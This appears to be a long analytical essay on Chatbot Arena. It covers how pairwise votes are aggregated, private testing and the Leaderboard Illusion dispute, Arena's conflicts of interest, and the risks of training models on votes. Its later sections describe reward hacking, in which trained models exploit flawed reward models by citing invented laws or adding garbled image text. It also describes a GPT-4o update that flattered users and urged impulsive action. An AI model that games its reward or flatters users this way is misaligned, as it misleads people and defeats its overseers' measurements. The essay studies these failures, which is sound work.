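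To address this, they had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, one version of the model preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of jailbreaks, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points. Scoring answers this way gives a near-veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. That is sensible for requests for bomb-making instructions, but it would work poorly for questions about abortion, where almost any answer will upset someone.

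### How much can the average person lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average benefit people can lose when a developer who wants to maximize it relies on votes. They assume that each option gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that each person votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own benefits. The formula multiplies the difference between two benefits by β, which measures how reliably people pick the option that benefits them more. If β is 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the better answer 99.3% of the time. A rule's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the option the rule chooses, calculated for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the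 average benefit they might have had.

If each person votes only once, no rule can guarantee a distortion below this value, provided there are many options:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, this is about 2.5. The worst case for the Borda count, and therefore for Bradley–Terry, is higher, but at most the square of that number, or 6.4.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a fifth of the population gets a benefit of 1 from a specialist model and nothing from its rivals, while everyone else gets 0.1 from each rival and nothing from the specialist. The specialist's average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any rival. The people who need it vote for it 99.3% of the time and the others 37.8% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The ranking would therefore put it level with models that provide less than half as much benefit on average.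 If only 19% of people needed it, it would come last.

The minority's preference in this example is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the minority's votes only four times as far from an even split. A person can't vote for an answer more than 100% of the time, so vote shares shift less and less as a preference grows stronger.

Training can make the worst case far worse. Developers usually keep a chatbot close to its starting point during training, so it may hardly ever write the best answer. That leaves weaker answers that people seldom compared with each other, and the reward model may rank them wrongly. Gölz and colleagues proved that in this setting the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

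These results describe what could happen in the least favorable population, and the loss may be small in an ordinary one. Nobody has measured how much each Arena visitor benefits from each model, and many philosophers and economists doubt that one person's benefit can be compared with another's on a common scale. Still, Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena and conclude that the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

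### Two populations with the same results

Votes can also hide whether the people on the losing side are always the same people. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, demonstrate this with two imaginary populations that each rank six models, a to f. In the first population, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second population has ten groups of equal size:

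| Group (10% each) | Ranking | Prefers a to b? | Prefers c to f? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c f d e | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | c b d f e a | No | Yes |
| 3 | c d a f b e | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | a e b f d c | Yes | No |
| 5 | b e d f a c | No | No |
| 6 | a d e f c b | Yes | No |
| 7 | a d e f b c | Yes | No |
| 8 | b c e f a d | No | Yes |
| 9 | b c e f d a | No | Yes |
| 10 | a c d f e b | Yes | Yes |

Six of the ten groups prefer a to b, so a beats b 60% of the time, as it does in the first population. Six groups also prefer c to f. In all 15 pairs, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the time in both populations. An arena that collected one vote from each person would get the same results from both populations and publish the same ranking, from a down to f.

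Suppose that people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. Model f ranks last in both populations, so nobody tries it. In the second population, everyone still finds their favorite among a, b and c, because f is their fourth choice. In the first, f is the favorite of 40% of people, who try only the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose local stability as a test of fairness for a top-k list (the k highest-ranked models). The list is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most a 1/k share of users prefers that model to everything on the list. If more than a third of users share a favorite, for example, a locally stable list of three must include it. The list a, b, c fails in the first population because 40% of people prefer f to all three. The list a, b, f passes because everyone's favorite is on it. A ranking is locally stable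 if its top two, its top three and every longer list from the top pass.

Their algorithm for building such lists has each user compare several pairs, to identify who still lacks a good option. It picks a few models that suit many people, sets those people aside, and picks the next models for those who remain, repeating until the list is full. To get a full ranking, one can build lists of increasing size and join them, or add one model at a time, always with the least satisfied users in mind.

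Haghtalab and colleagues proved only a weak guarantee for the algorithm. With a list of k models, the share of users who prefer an excluded model to every model on the list can be as high as about 16/k, which is no limit for lists of 16 models or fewer. The method did much better in simulations. They took the 20 highest-ranked models from LMArena's 2025 data and simulated users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each category's central ranking came from the votes on its prompts, and the simulated users' rankings varied around that ranking by a low, medium or high amount.

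With low scatter, the standard Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for its top-4 and top-5 lists. More than a fifth of the simulated users preferred one excluded model to all five models on the top-5 list. With medium scatter, only the top-5 list failed. With high scatter, every list was stable because no large group of users still preferred the same excluded model to every model on the list. Both new rankings were stable for every list at every level of scatter.

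These simulated users represent kinds of prompts. One person who asks for code and then a poem would count as two users, and two people who disagree about the same poem would belong to the same category. The simulation therefore shows that Arena's ranking can neglect a sizeable group of tasks. It is unknown whether the ranking also neglects a group of people, because the public data do not identify voters.

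### Does any of this matter in practice?

The evidence so far comes mostly from proofs and invented populations, so a defender of Arena may reasonably ask whether real votes have the same problems. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the one-score assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

If each model has one true score, two models' results against the same opponents should predict how they will do against each other. This worked well on average for unrelated models, but less well for related ones. Results against shared opponents predicted that Meta's Llama 3 70B would win 60.3% of its battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B. It won 64.7% of 7,797 battles that had a winner.

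Bakshi and colleagues measured how decisive votes are by fitting a multiplier for the predicted log-odds that depends on how closely two models are related. The best fit was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%.

This is probably because near-copies share most of their strengths and quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better version wins more consistently. Choices between very different models depend more on personal taste. The effect shrank from 1.37 to 1.19 when the researchers counted each tie as half a win for both sides, as Arena does. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction.

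The leaderboard order barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.9999. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the misjudged battles had little influence on the order. The error mainly affects developers who use the scores to estimate how often a new version will beat the old one.

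The defenders can therefore fairly reply that, although the one-score assumption is false, this hardly affects the order of the models on real data. Petrova and colleagues also found a clear overall winner, which suggests that a single ranking can identify a widely liked model. A buyer who wants a rough guide to which chatbots most voters prefer has little reason to worry about Condorcet cycles.

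But this reply covers only one kind of defect. The corrected ranking still gives every model one score, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if Arena replaced its Borda-like rule with majority rule or local stability. It also doesn't show how strongly the losing side objected to any result.

It also can't show whether the same people keep losing. In both of the six-model populations, a beats b and b beats c 60% of the time. If one score per model could describe these votes, a would beat c about 69% of the time, but it wins only 60%. Bakshi and colleagues' test would detect this mismatch in both populations but couldn't tell the two populations apart. They acknowledge that Arena's votes cannot separate the effect of similar answers from the effect of voters with different tastes. To separate them, an arena would need to collect several votes from each person and record which votes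 came from the same person.

### Alternatives to one ranking for everyone

The simplest change is to publish a separate ranking for each kind of task, as Arena already does. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method Haghtalab and colleagues discuss, goes further and calculates a ranking for each prompt. These rankings help people who care about only one kind of task, such as programming. They don't resolve disagreements between people who want different answers to the same prompt, as they might on abortion. Moondra and colleagues found that rankings for single tasks predicted individual votes on those tasks hardly any better than the global ranking did. Rankings for single languages did much better, but the researchers tested them on the same votes they had used to fit them, which overstates the accuracy of rankings based on small groups.

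Moondra and colleagues prefer a small portfolio, a set of rankings or models chosen so that nearly everyone finds at least one satisfactory. They count a vote as covered by a ranking if the ranking gave the winning answer a high enough probability. In their analysis of Arena data, five rankings together covered 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

This comparison doesn't prove that the public consists of five groups with coherent tastes. Each vote has only two possible outcomes, and it counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it confidently. A confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, even if voters had flipped coins.

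A portfolio still makes sense for a buyer, who can try a few varied models and keep one. It is less useful to a company training the default chatbot for millions of people, because many of them will never change a setting and the company would still have to choose which model they get.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, a voting rule that draws the winner at random. The rule sets the probabilities so that, against any other option, the option drawn wins at least as many votes on average as it loses. If one option beats every rival by majority vote, it gets a probability of 100%, so B would win the five-voter example that the Borda count gave to A. In the cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, each model gets a probability of one third. When the public has no consistent favorite, a chatbot trained this way would give different answers at different times.

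The rule resists clones and achieves the lowest worst-case distortion in Gölz and colleagues' analysis. Developers can approximate it with an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people would not vote down in favor of any alternative.

However, a maximal lottery can leave minorities with nothing they want. In Haghtalab and colleagues' first population, model a beats every rival by 60% to 40%, so the lottery always selects a, and 40% of people always get the model they like least. The same would happen with a majority of 51%. When the lottery does vary its answers, the variation may be hard to justify to the people who receive them. Varying the answer to a question about the best novel is harmless, but two patients who ask about the same dose should not get different advice because the majority preferences form a cycle.

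The most radical proposal is to stop combining preferences wherever possible. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models trained on pooled votes serve an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the trained model will be direct with everybody, whereas a personalized model could give each group the style it prefers. Developers can personalize a model by including notes on each user's preferences in the prompt or by training a small add-on for each user. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a personalization benchmark.

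For matters of style, personalization is probably the best answer to the 60–40 problem, because each person can get the style they prefer. The woman writing to her landlord could have a warm letter and her neighbor a blunt one. But a model that learns what people like can also learn how to flatter them, and Gârbacea names several risks of personalization, including filter bubbles, values that become harder to change, and psychological manipulation.

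Gârbacea proposes personalizing models within safety rules that apply to every user. Those rules cannot themselves be personalized. If the tenant wants her letter to cite a law that doesn't exist, her landlord has an interest in whether the model complies but no say in her settings. Someone has to decide for both of them which requests a model should refuse, and people's preferences conflict on that question too.

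## Who controls the sampling, the counting and the data

The tenant only chooses between two letters to her landlord. Arena decides which models can enter, how often each one appears, which votes to discard, which statistical adjustments to apply by default, which results to publish and who receives the data. Each of these decisions can change a ranking even if every visitor votes as before. The requirement of publicity and accountability therefore concerns Arena more than the voters.

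### What Arena decides

Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena ranks only models that the public can use, but it lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. Up to 80% of battles may therefore include a model that its developer never releases.

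The rules on how often models appear have become vaguer. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) published exact sampling weights. A new model had a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and 1 after its release, while models in the top ten had a weight of 3. Under Arena's policy dated April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments such as showing new and leading models more often. The current policy keeps the adjustments but omits the examples. Arena says it reweights the battles so that its choice of pairings cannot bias the scores. A model that appears less often still has a wider margin of error, and its developer sees fewer prompts.

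Arena also discards votes. In July 2025, it reported that its filter for repetitive prompts removed about 10% of all votes, and that it also dropped conversations in which users tried to identify the model, which accounted for less than 4%. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These precautions are sensible, and the rankings changed little when Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026.

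Arena can also add votes, as it did when it decided to count the battles it inserts into 10% of ordinary chats. These battles involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, so counting them changed the mix of questions Arena uses to rank models.

### A competitor's audit

The most detailed outside study of these decisions began in 2024, when researchers at the AI company Cohere noticed that one of the company's models seemed to appear in few battles. They raised this with the organizers that November and learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

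*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and would benefit from several of the changes the paper recommends. The paper discloses this, and the other five authors came from universities and a non-profit institute.

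To find the private tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them and attributed each model to the developer it consistently named. They found 27 private versions from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 in the separate ranking for models that interpret images. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and they may not be typical because the three months included a major Meta launch.

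Singh and colleagues also estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in. OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% and Google's for 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. Since every battle involves two models, 20.4% of appearances could mean that an OpenAI model took part in as many as 41% of battles.

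A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt sent to that model. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public data or request a 20% share. Developers can train on this data to do better in later battles.

On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of the battles Singh and colleagues collected. The highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

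The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had in effect been retired because they hardly ever appeared in battles any more, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. The gap is fairly small and could have arisen without any intent to favor proprietary developers, for instance if more of the open models were old or weak.

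Retiring a model can affect the ranking because the prompts change over time. For example, a model that wrote excellent Russian would have had little chance to show it if it left the site before the audience became more international. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of tasks shifted, and removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. They invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but doesn't measure how much it distorted Arena's.

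### Why the best of several scores is too high

Publishing only the best of several private scores inflates the result even if all the versions are the same.

Suppose a developer enters identical copies of one model, and each copy's score is independently either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. With one copy, the expected error is zero. With two copies, both scores are too low only a quarter of the time, so the higher score is on average 5 points too high. With ten copies, the best score is too high in all but one case in 1,024, so the developer gains almost 10 points on average without improving the model.

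Real errors roughly follow a bell curve, so the best score keeps rising slowly as the number of copies grows:

expected best score = true score + c_N × σ

Here σ is the standard error of each score, and c_N depends on the number of copies, N. c_N is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. If σ is 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies will on average score 20 points too high.

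Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organizers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A developer that always published the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average.

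In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena accepts that this bias exists but estimates it at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a bias of that size. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, depending on how many votes are ties, and multiplying this by 2.25 gives 11 to 14 points. LMArena adds that the bias shrinks as new votes come in. If a model's first 3,000 votes put its score 11 points too high and the next 9,000 are unbiased, its combined score will be about 3 points too high.

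An 11-point lead is small, but the top models' scores are so close that it could move a model up several places. The bias is largest at launch, when a new score is likely to get the most attention.

The gain can be much larger if the versions differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. LMArena argues that picking the better version is good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defense of testing but a weaker defense of the ranking, which may compare the best of one developer's 27 attempts with another's only attempt. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models ranked above a stronger one in this way.

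### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta was publicly embarrassed in April 2025 over the leaderboard entry that followed its 27 private tests. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes, without naming Meta, that the developer's public entry appeared in second place after these tests. The entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version of Llama 4 that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. People could download a different version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but that version had no score yet.

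The organizers said Meta should have made the customization clearer and that its "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to rank the downloadable version, and said they were updating their rules.

By April 2026, Arena required any developer that wanted a public score before release to confirm in writing that the model on Arena was identical to the one it would release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the ranking until it has retested the model. This rule addresses the problem directly and shows that a complaint can lead to a correction. It still depends partly on the developer's word, because outsiders cannot inspect a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

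### Arena's reply to the audit

LMArena disputed several of the audit's claims, including that open-source models received only 8.8% of the data. LMArena put the share for open models at 40.9% and said the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama. In their May 2025 version, Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, so the two sides now roughly agree on this share.

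LMArena and the researchers also disagreed about how much private testing could raise a score. LMArena objected to a claim of 100 points or more because it came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how much the model versions differed. The objection is correct, because a larger spread automatically produces a larger gain. The main text of the paper's May version gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 model versions, though a summary box still lists about 100 points for 10. Neither figure measures what Meta gained, because its private scores are not public.

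LMArena also complained that the researchers had left out the margins of error for the two identical copies. The May version includes them.

The two sides still disagree about whether large developers got special treatment. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that larger labs test more because they build more. It counted nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as from OpenAI or xAI. It also says its testing policy had been public since March 2024. But it promised at the same time to "explicitly state" that all developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear and that some small labs may not have known they could.

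LMArena acknowledges that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. In their 2024 paper, the founders had proposed choosing pairs of models to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. Both aims are defensible, but showing the best models more often gives more data to developers that are already ahead.

Several corrections followed. LMArena promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. In September it began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had first been tested anonymously, until enough new votes came in.

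Arena did not adopt the two strongest recommendations, which were to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a few private versions, such as three at a time. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during a test, and Arena sends them the results privately. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

LMArena defends the secrecy by saying it has always published results only for models that people can use. Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping unfinished products secret, but this does not justify hiding how many versions they tested. Singh and colleagues asked developers to disclose that number. Doing so would let readers estimate how much of a score might be due to luck, while revealing little about the products.

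### What an outsider can check

Arena has become more open about its calculations since the dispute. In November 2025, it began giving each model a unique rank along with a "rank spread", the range of places the model could occupy given the margins of error. Suppose a model has the third-highest score, only one rival is clearly ahead of it, and one lower-ranked model is too close to separate from it. Arena now lists that model as third with a spread of 2 to 4, while the founders' original method would have placed it joint second.

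A month later, LMArena released *Arena-Rank*, the code that calculates all of its rankings, under a license that lets anyone use it. In April 2026, the company published the complete history of its leaderboards as a dataset. Outsiders can now see when scores shifted and compare the shifts with the company's log of changes, but the dataset doesn't include the votes that produced the scores.

| Decision | What outsiders can see | What they cannot check |
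|---|---|---|
| Which models enter | The entry rules and a list of retired models | How many private versions each developer tested |
| How often each model appears | General principles | The current odds of each pairing |
| Which votes count | Descriptions of the filters | Whether the filters removed honest votes |
| Which adjustments are standard | The code and a log of changes | Their effect on the full set of votes |
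| Which results Arena publishes | Past public rankings | Scores that developers received privately |
| Who receives the data | Samples released to the public | What each developer received |

The full record of votes is the most important missing item. In May 2025, LMArena said that from July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with model names, so that anyone could reproduce the scores. In its 2026 policy, Arena says only that it releases "a fraction of the data", yet still claims that anyone can audit the leaderboard.

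The code's instructions use LMArena's public dataset of about 140,000 votes from 2025. Because those votes are spread across about 50 models, each model's score has a margin of error of around 9 points either way. The dataset also contains none of the models released since. An outsider can therefore check that the formula works as described but cannot confirm today's scores. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, but a list of model names and votes would reveal almost nothing about the voters.

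A change log is also less useful when it omits the reasons for changes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four rankings using only votes cast since July 1. The log records the change but not why Arena excluded the earlier votes or treated this model differently.

### Scores before anyone has voted

Since July 2026, Arena has scored some models without using people's votes on them. According to Arena, its AutoEval system gives a new model a score in under an hour. The new model answers real prompts from Arena battles, and a reward model trained on millions of past votes compares its answers with the existing ones. The reward model splits each vote between the two answers, for example 0.7 to one and 0.3 to the other. Arena combines these artificial votes with people's votes on other models and calculates the score as usual. It labels the result "AutoEval" until enough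 people have voted on the new model.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at more than 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

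This is a strong result for separating good models from mediocre ones, but it is less reassuring for ranking the top models. If the top 50 models are spread evenly over 50 points, about a third of the pairs among them are less than 10 points apart. The reward model also has to predict how people would react to qualities that no earlier model had.

AutoEval is a useful forecast, and its label makes clear that it isn't a vote. But it cannot support the claim that the public has chosen a model, because nobody has yet compared that model's answers with a rival's. It could also make selective testing easier. Arena suggests using it to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation. A developer could try dozens of versions this way, and visitors would never see most of them, so counting the codenamed models on the site would no longer reveal how many the developer had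 tried.

### Can a company rank its own customers?

Arena launched its paid evaluation service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that annualized revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) reached $30 million by December and $100 million in June 2026. According to the research firm Sacra, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, and this income is not guaranteed to continue.

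Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). In its announcement, translated by IT之家, Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was starting to take on that role. Earlier that year, TechCrunch had asked the founders on a podcast whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest.

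Arena has a conflict of interest because its income depends partly on companies whose products it ranks. There is no public evidence that it has changed a score to please a customer. The private tests that Singh and colleagues documented took place before Arena's paid AI Evaluations service existed, so fees from that service cannot explain them. But the service now gives Arena a financial reason to keep private testing attractive to developers.

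Arena has a serious argument for its neutrality. Voters don't know which models they are judging, so a developer cannot buy their votes directly, and the formula is public. A ranking that people believed was for sale would lose its value to customers, including rival developers, who would quickly complain if Arena favored one of them. But reputation is an imperfect safeguard. Credit-rating agencies also depend on trust and take fees from the companies whose debt they rate, yet before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

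Rivalry between customers also protects against only some kinds of bias. Google would object if Arena secretly favored OpenAI, but both companies benefit from being able to test privately and withhold bad results. Neither has much reason to demand a rule that would help a university lab or ordinary readers of the rankings. Cohere could challenge the system because it had engineers, its own data from the site and a commercial reason to investigate.

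Arena also has its own products to promote. In October 2026, it released a new version of Max, which sends each request to the model that seems best suited to it. Arena advertised Max by its performance in Agent Arena, Arena's own ranking of AI agents. It had also trained an image generator that reached second place in one of Arena's rankings. A company can report such results honestly, but it is not a third party when it ranks its own products, so outsiders need to be able to check those results in particular.

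Arena could separate the people who sell evaluations from those who decide on sampling, filters and rankings without losing its customers. It could also let an independent auditor inspect the full vote record and the private tests, under a confidentiality agreement to protect developers' secrets. Arena now writes the rules, applies them and decides what to do about complaints. A voter who suspects that a filter has wrongly removed her votes can email the company or comment on GitHub, but she could not tell from the public data whether her votes counted.

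## What changes when votes become a training target

A developer who trained a model on Arena's votes could end up with a worse model, even if outsiders confirmed that Arena had counted every vote correctly. A ranking compares answers that models already give, while training produces new answers and reinforces whichever ones score highest, including any that score highly because of a flaw in the scoring.

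### How a useful score goes wrong

The reward model learns to predict votes, and training then makes the answers it grades highly more common. Some of these answers get high grades because of a trait other than quality that voters tend to reward, such as a confident tone. People then vote on the new model's answers, and the developer can train the next reward model on those votes and repeat the process. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes many rounds of this kind, with either a reward model or an AI judge grading the answers.

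*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong, which fits the letter about the broken boiler. Before training, a model writes a good letter 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a bad one, which cites an invented law, 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's grade is 60% quality and 40% something irrelevant, which here could be how authoritative the letter sounds. If the bad letter scores 1 for sounding authoritative and the others score 0, the grades are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad letter gets the highest grade.

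Before training, the flaw hardly matters. The model rarely writes the bad letter, and the grades put the two common letters in the right order. Training then changes how often the model writes each one:

new share ∝ old share × exp(r/λ)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", r is the grade, and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A lower λ gives the grade more influence.

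| | Good letter | Mediocre letter | Invented law | Average grade | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Mild training (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Hard training (λ = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild training improves the letters. Hard training raises the average grade further, so a developer who watched only the grade would see steady progress. But most letters now cite the invented law, and their average quality is far below where it began.

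This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Singh and colleagues state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The grade was a good measure of the letters the model usually wrote, but training moved the model toward a letter that the grade measured badly.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some flaws in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model grades every answer too high by the same amount, the order of the answers stays the same and the error does no damage in training. Errors matter when they favor answers that training can make more common. The known arena biases toward longer and more cheerful answers are of this kind, because a chatbot can easily learn to write such answers.

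In a classic 2022 study, Gao and colleagues trained models against one reward model and checked the results with another that they had held back, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains. The gap between the two scores grew predictably as training continued.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in models trained on grades based on written criteria. On difficult health questions, the grade at first rose together with a separate "gold" score, used as a stand-in for true quality. After about 240 training steps, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the grade kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Developers therefore cannot avoid the problem simply by replacing votes with written criteria.

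Fresh votes offer some protection, because people can vote against a trick once they see it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed the decline, though each round helped less than the one before. New votes correct only the faults that voters notice. If the tenant's neighbors also believe in the invented law, their votes will keep rewarding it.

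### How developers get Arena's data

Arena's organizers have long expected developers to use its data to improve their models. In a March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024) promised to periodically share 20% of the votes with the public, along with the prompts, answers and model names. It also offered early access to developers "who wish to improve their models". Each developer could request battles that included its own model, sometimes without the opposing model's name. The public data includes a release of about 100,000 battles with their prompts, as well as 140,000 conversations from 2025.

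Arena data appear to be useful for training. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts similar to those on the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% with 70% arena data, a relative gain of 112%.

LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI, so the result does not show that a model's Arena score would rise by nearly as much. The experiment also does not show why the models improved. They may have learned habits that the judge happened to like, which Singh and colleagues worry about and call overfitting. Or they may have become better at the kinds of request people bring to Arena, which is what training is supposed to achieve. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the same models on other tasks and with people who don't use Arena.

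Developers can tailor a model to appeal to voters even without a large dataset, as Meta did with its Llama 4 Maverick entry.

### Arena trains on its own votes

Arena itself has produced the clearest evidence of what happens when a developer optimizes for arena votes. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about five million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 models. They filtered out careless voters, trained a reward model on the remaining votes, and used it to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared the trained model's images with the original model's on 1,000 prompts from Arena. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

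When the researchers trained on the vote reward alone, the best version won 50.7% of comparisons. The reward kept rising as training continued, but the judge's quality ratings soon stopped improving and then fell. The images remained at least as attractive as the original model's but left out more and more of what users had asked for. A second generator, Ideogram-4, won only 26.6% of comparisons with its original version, even though the researchers had added a reward for rendering text correctly.

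The researchers also tried PickScore, a publicly available reward model trained on an open dataset of people's choices between images. FLUX.2-dev won 46.1% of comparisons after training on PickScore alone, so the problem was not limited to Arena's voters.

Ban and colleagues attribute the problem to scoring everything people like about an image with a single number. If a user asks for a ferry and a market, a beautiful picture without the ferry can score higher than a plain one with both. It is also easier for the model to make pictures prettier than to get every detail right, so it learns to make them prettier. Missing details decide few battles, so votes carry little information about them. Votes on chatbots may likewise carry little information about factual accuracy, which was only weakly related to votes in Arena's own audit.

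This is why the researchers added written criteria. An AI model turned each of 10,000 prompts into a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions. For a coloring-book page, the questions included whether the image contained moons and whether the skulls were tiny. A second AI model answered the questions for each generated image, and the share of "yes" answers became a reward. Another checklist penalized unrequested additions, but only for prompts that required strict adherence, since someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy to get some flowers too.

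With both checklists, the win rate rose to 64.2%, but the model had found new ways to exploit the reward. The researchers examined 205 of its failures and found that it often added garbled text to images and made requested storybook illustrations look like photographs. They built a detector for each fault that cancels any positive vote reward for an image with that fault. Avoiding the fault adds no reward, so the model cannot raise its score just by passing the detectors' checks. A version that added a bonus for passing had a win rate of only 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the version that only cancelled rewards. Averaging the models trained with and without the detectors brought the win rate to 66.0%.

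Arena's visitors then compared each finished model blindly with other generators. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points, which corresponds to beating its original version about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, plus or minus 13. Three proprietary models scored higher than either, so the second place Arena announced for FLUX.2-dev seems to have been among open models.

Gemini models wrote the checklists and judged most of the results, which could favor models trained on those checklists. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the version with both checklists a win rate of 56.1%, well below Gemini's 64.2%. The blind human votes are therefore important evidence that the improvement to FLUX.2-dev was real. But the researchers entered into the live ranking only models trained with the criteria, so we don't know whether Arena's visitors would have rejected the model trained on votes alone for leaving out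 the ferry or chosen its pretty picture anyway.

### What happened with GPT-4o

The best-known failure in a widely used chatbot came from users' ratings rather than arena votes. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

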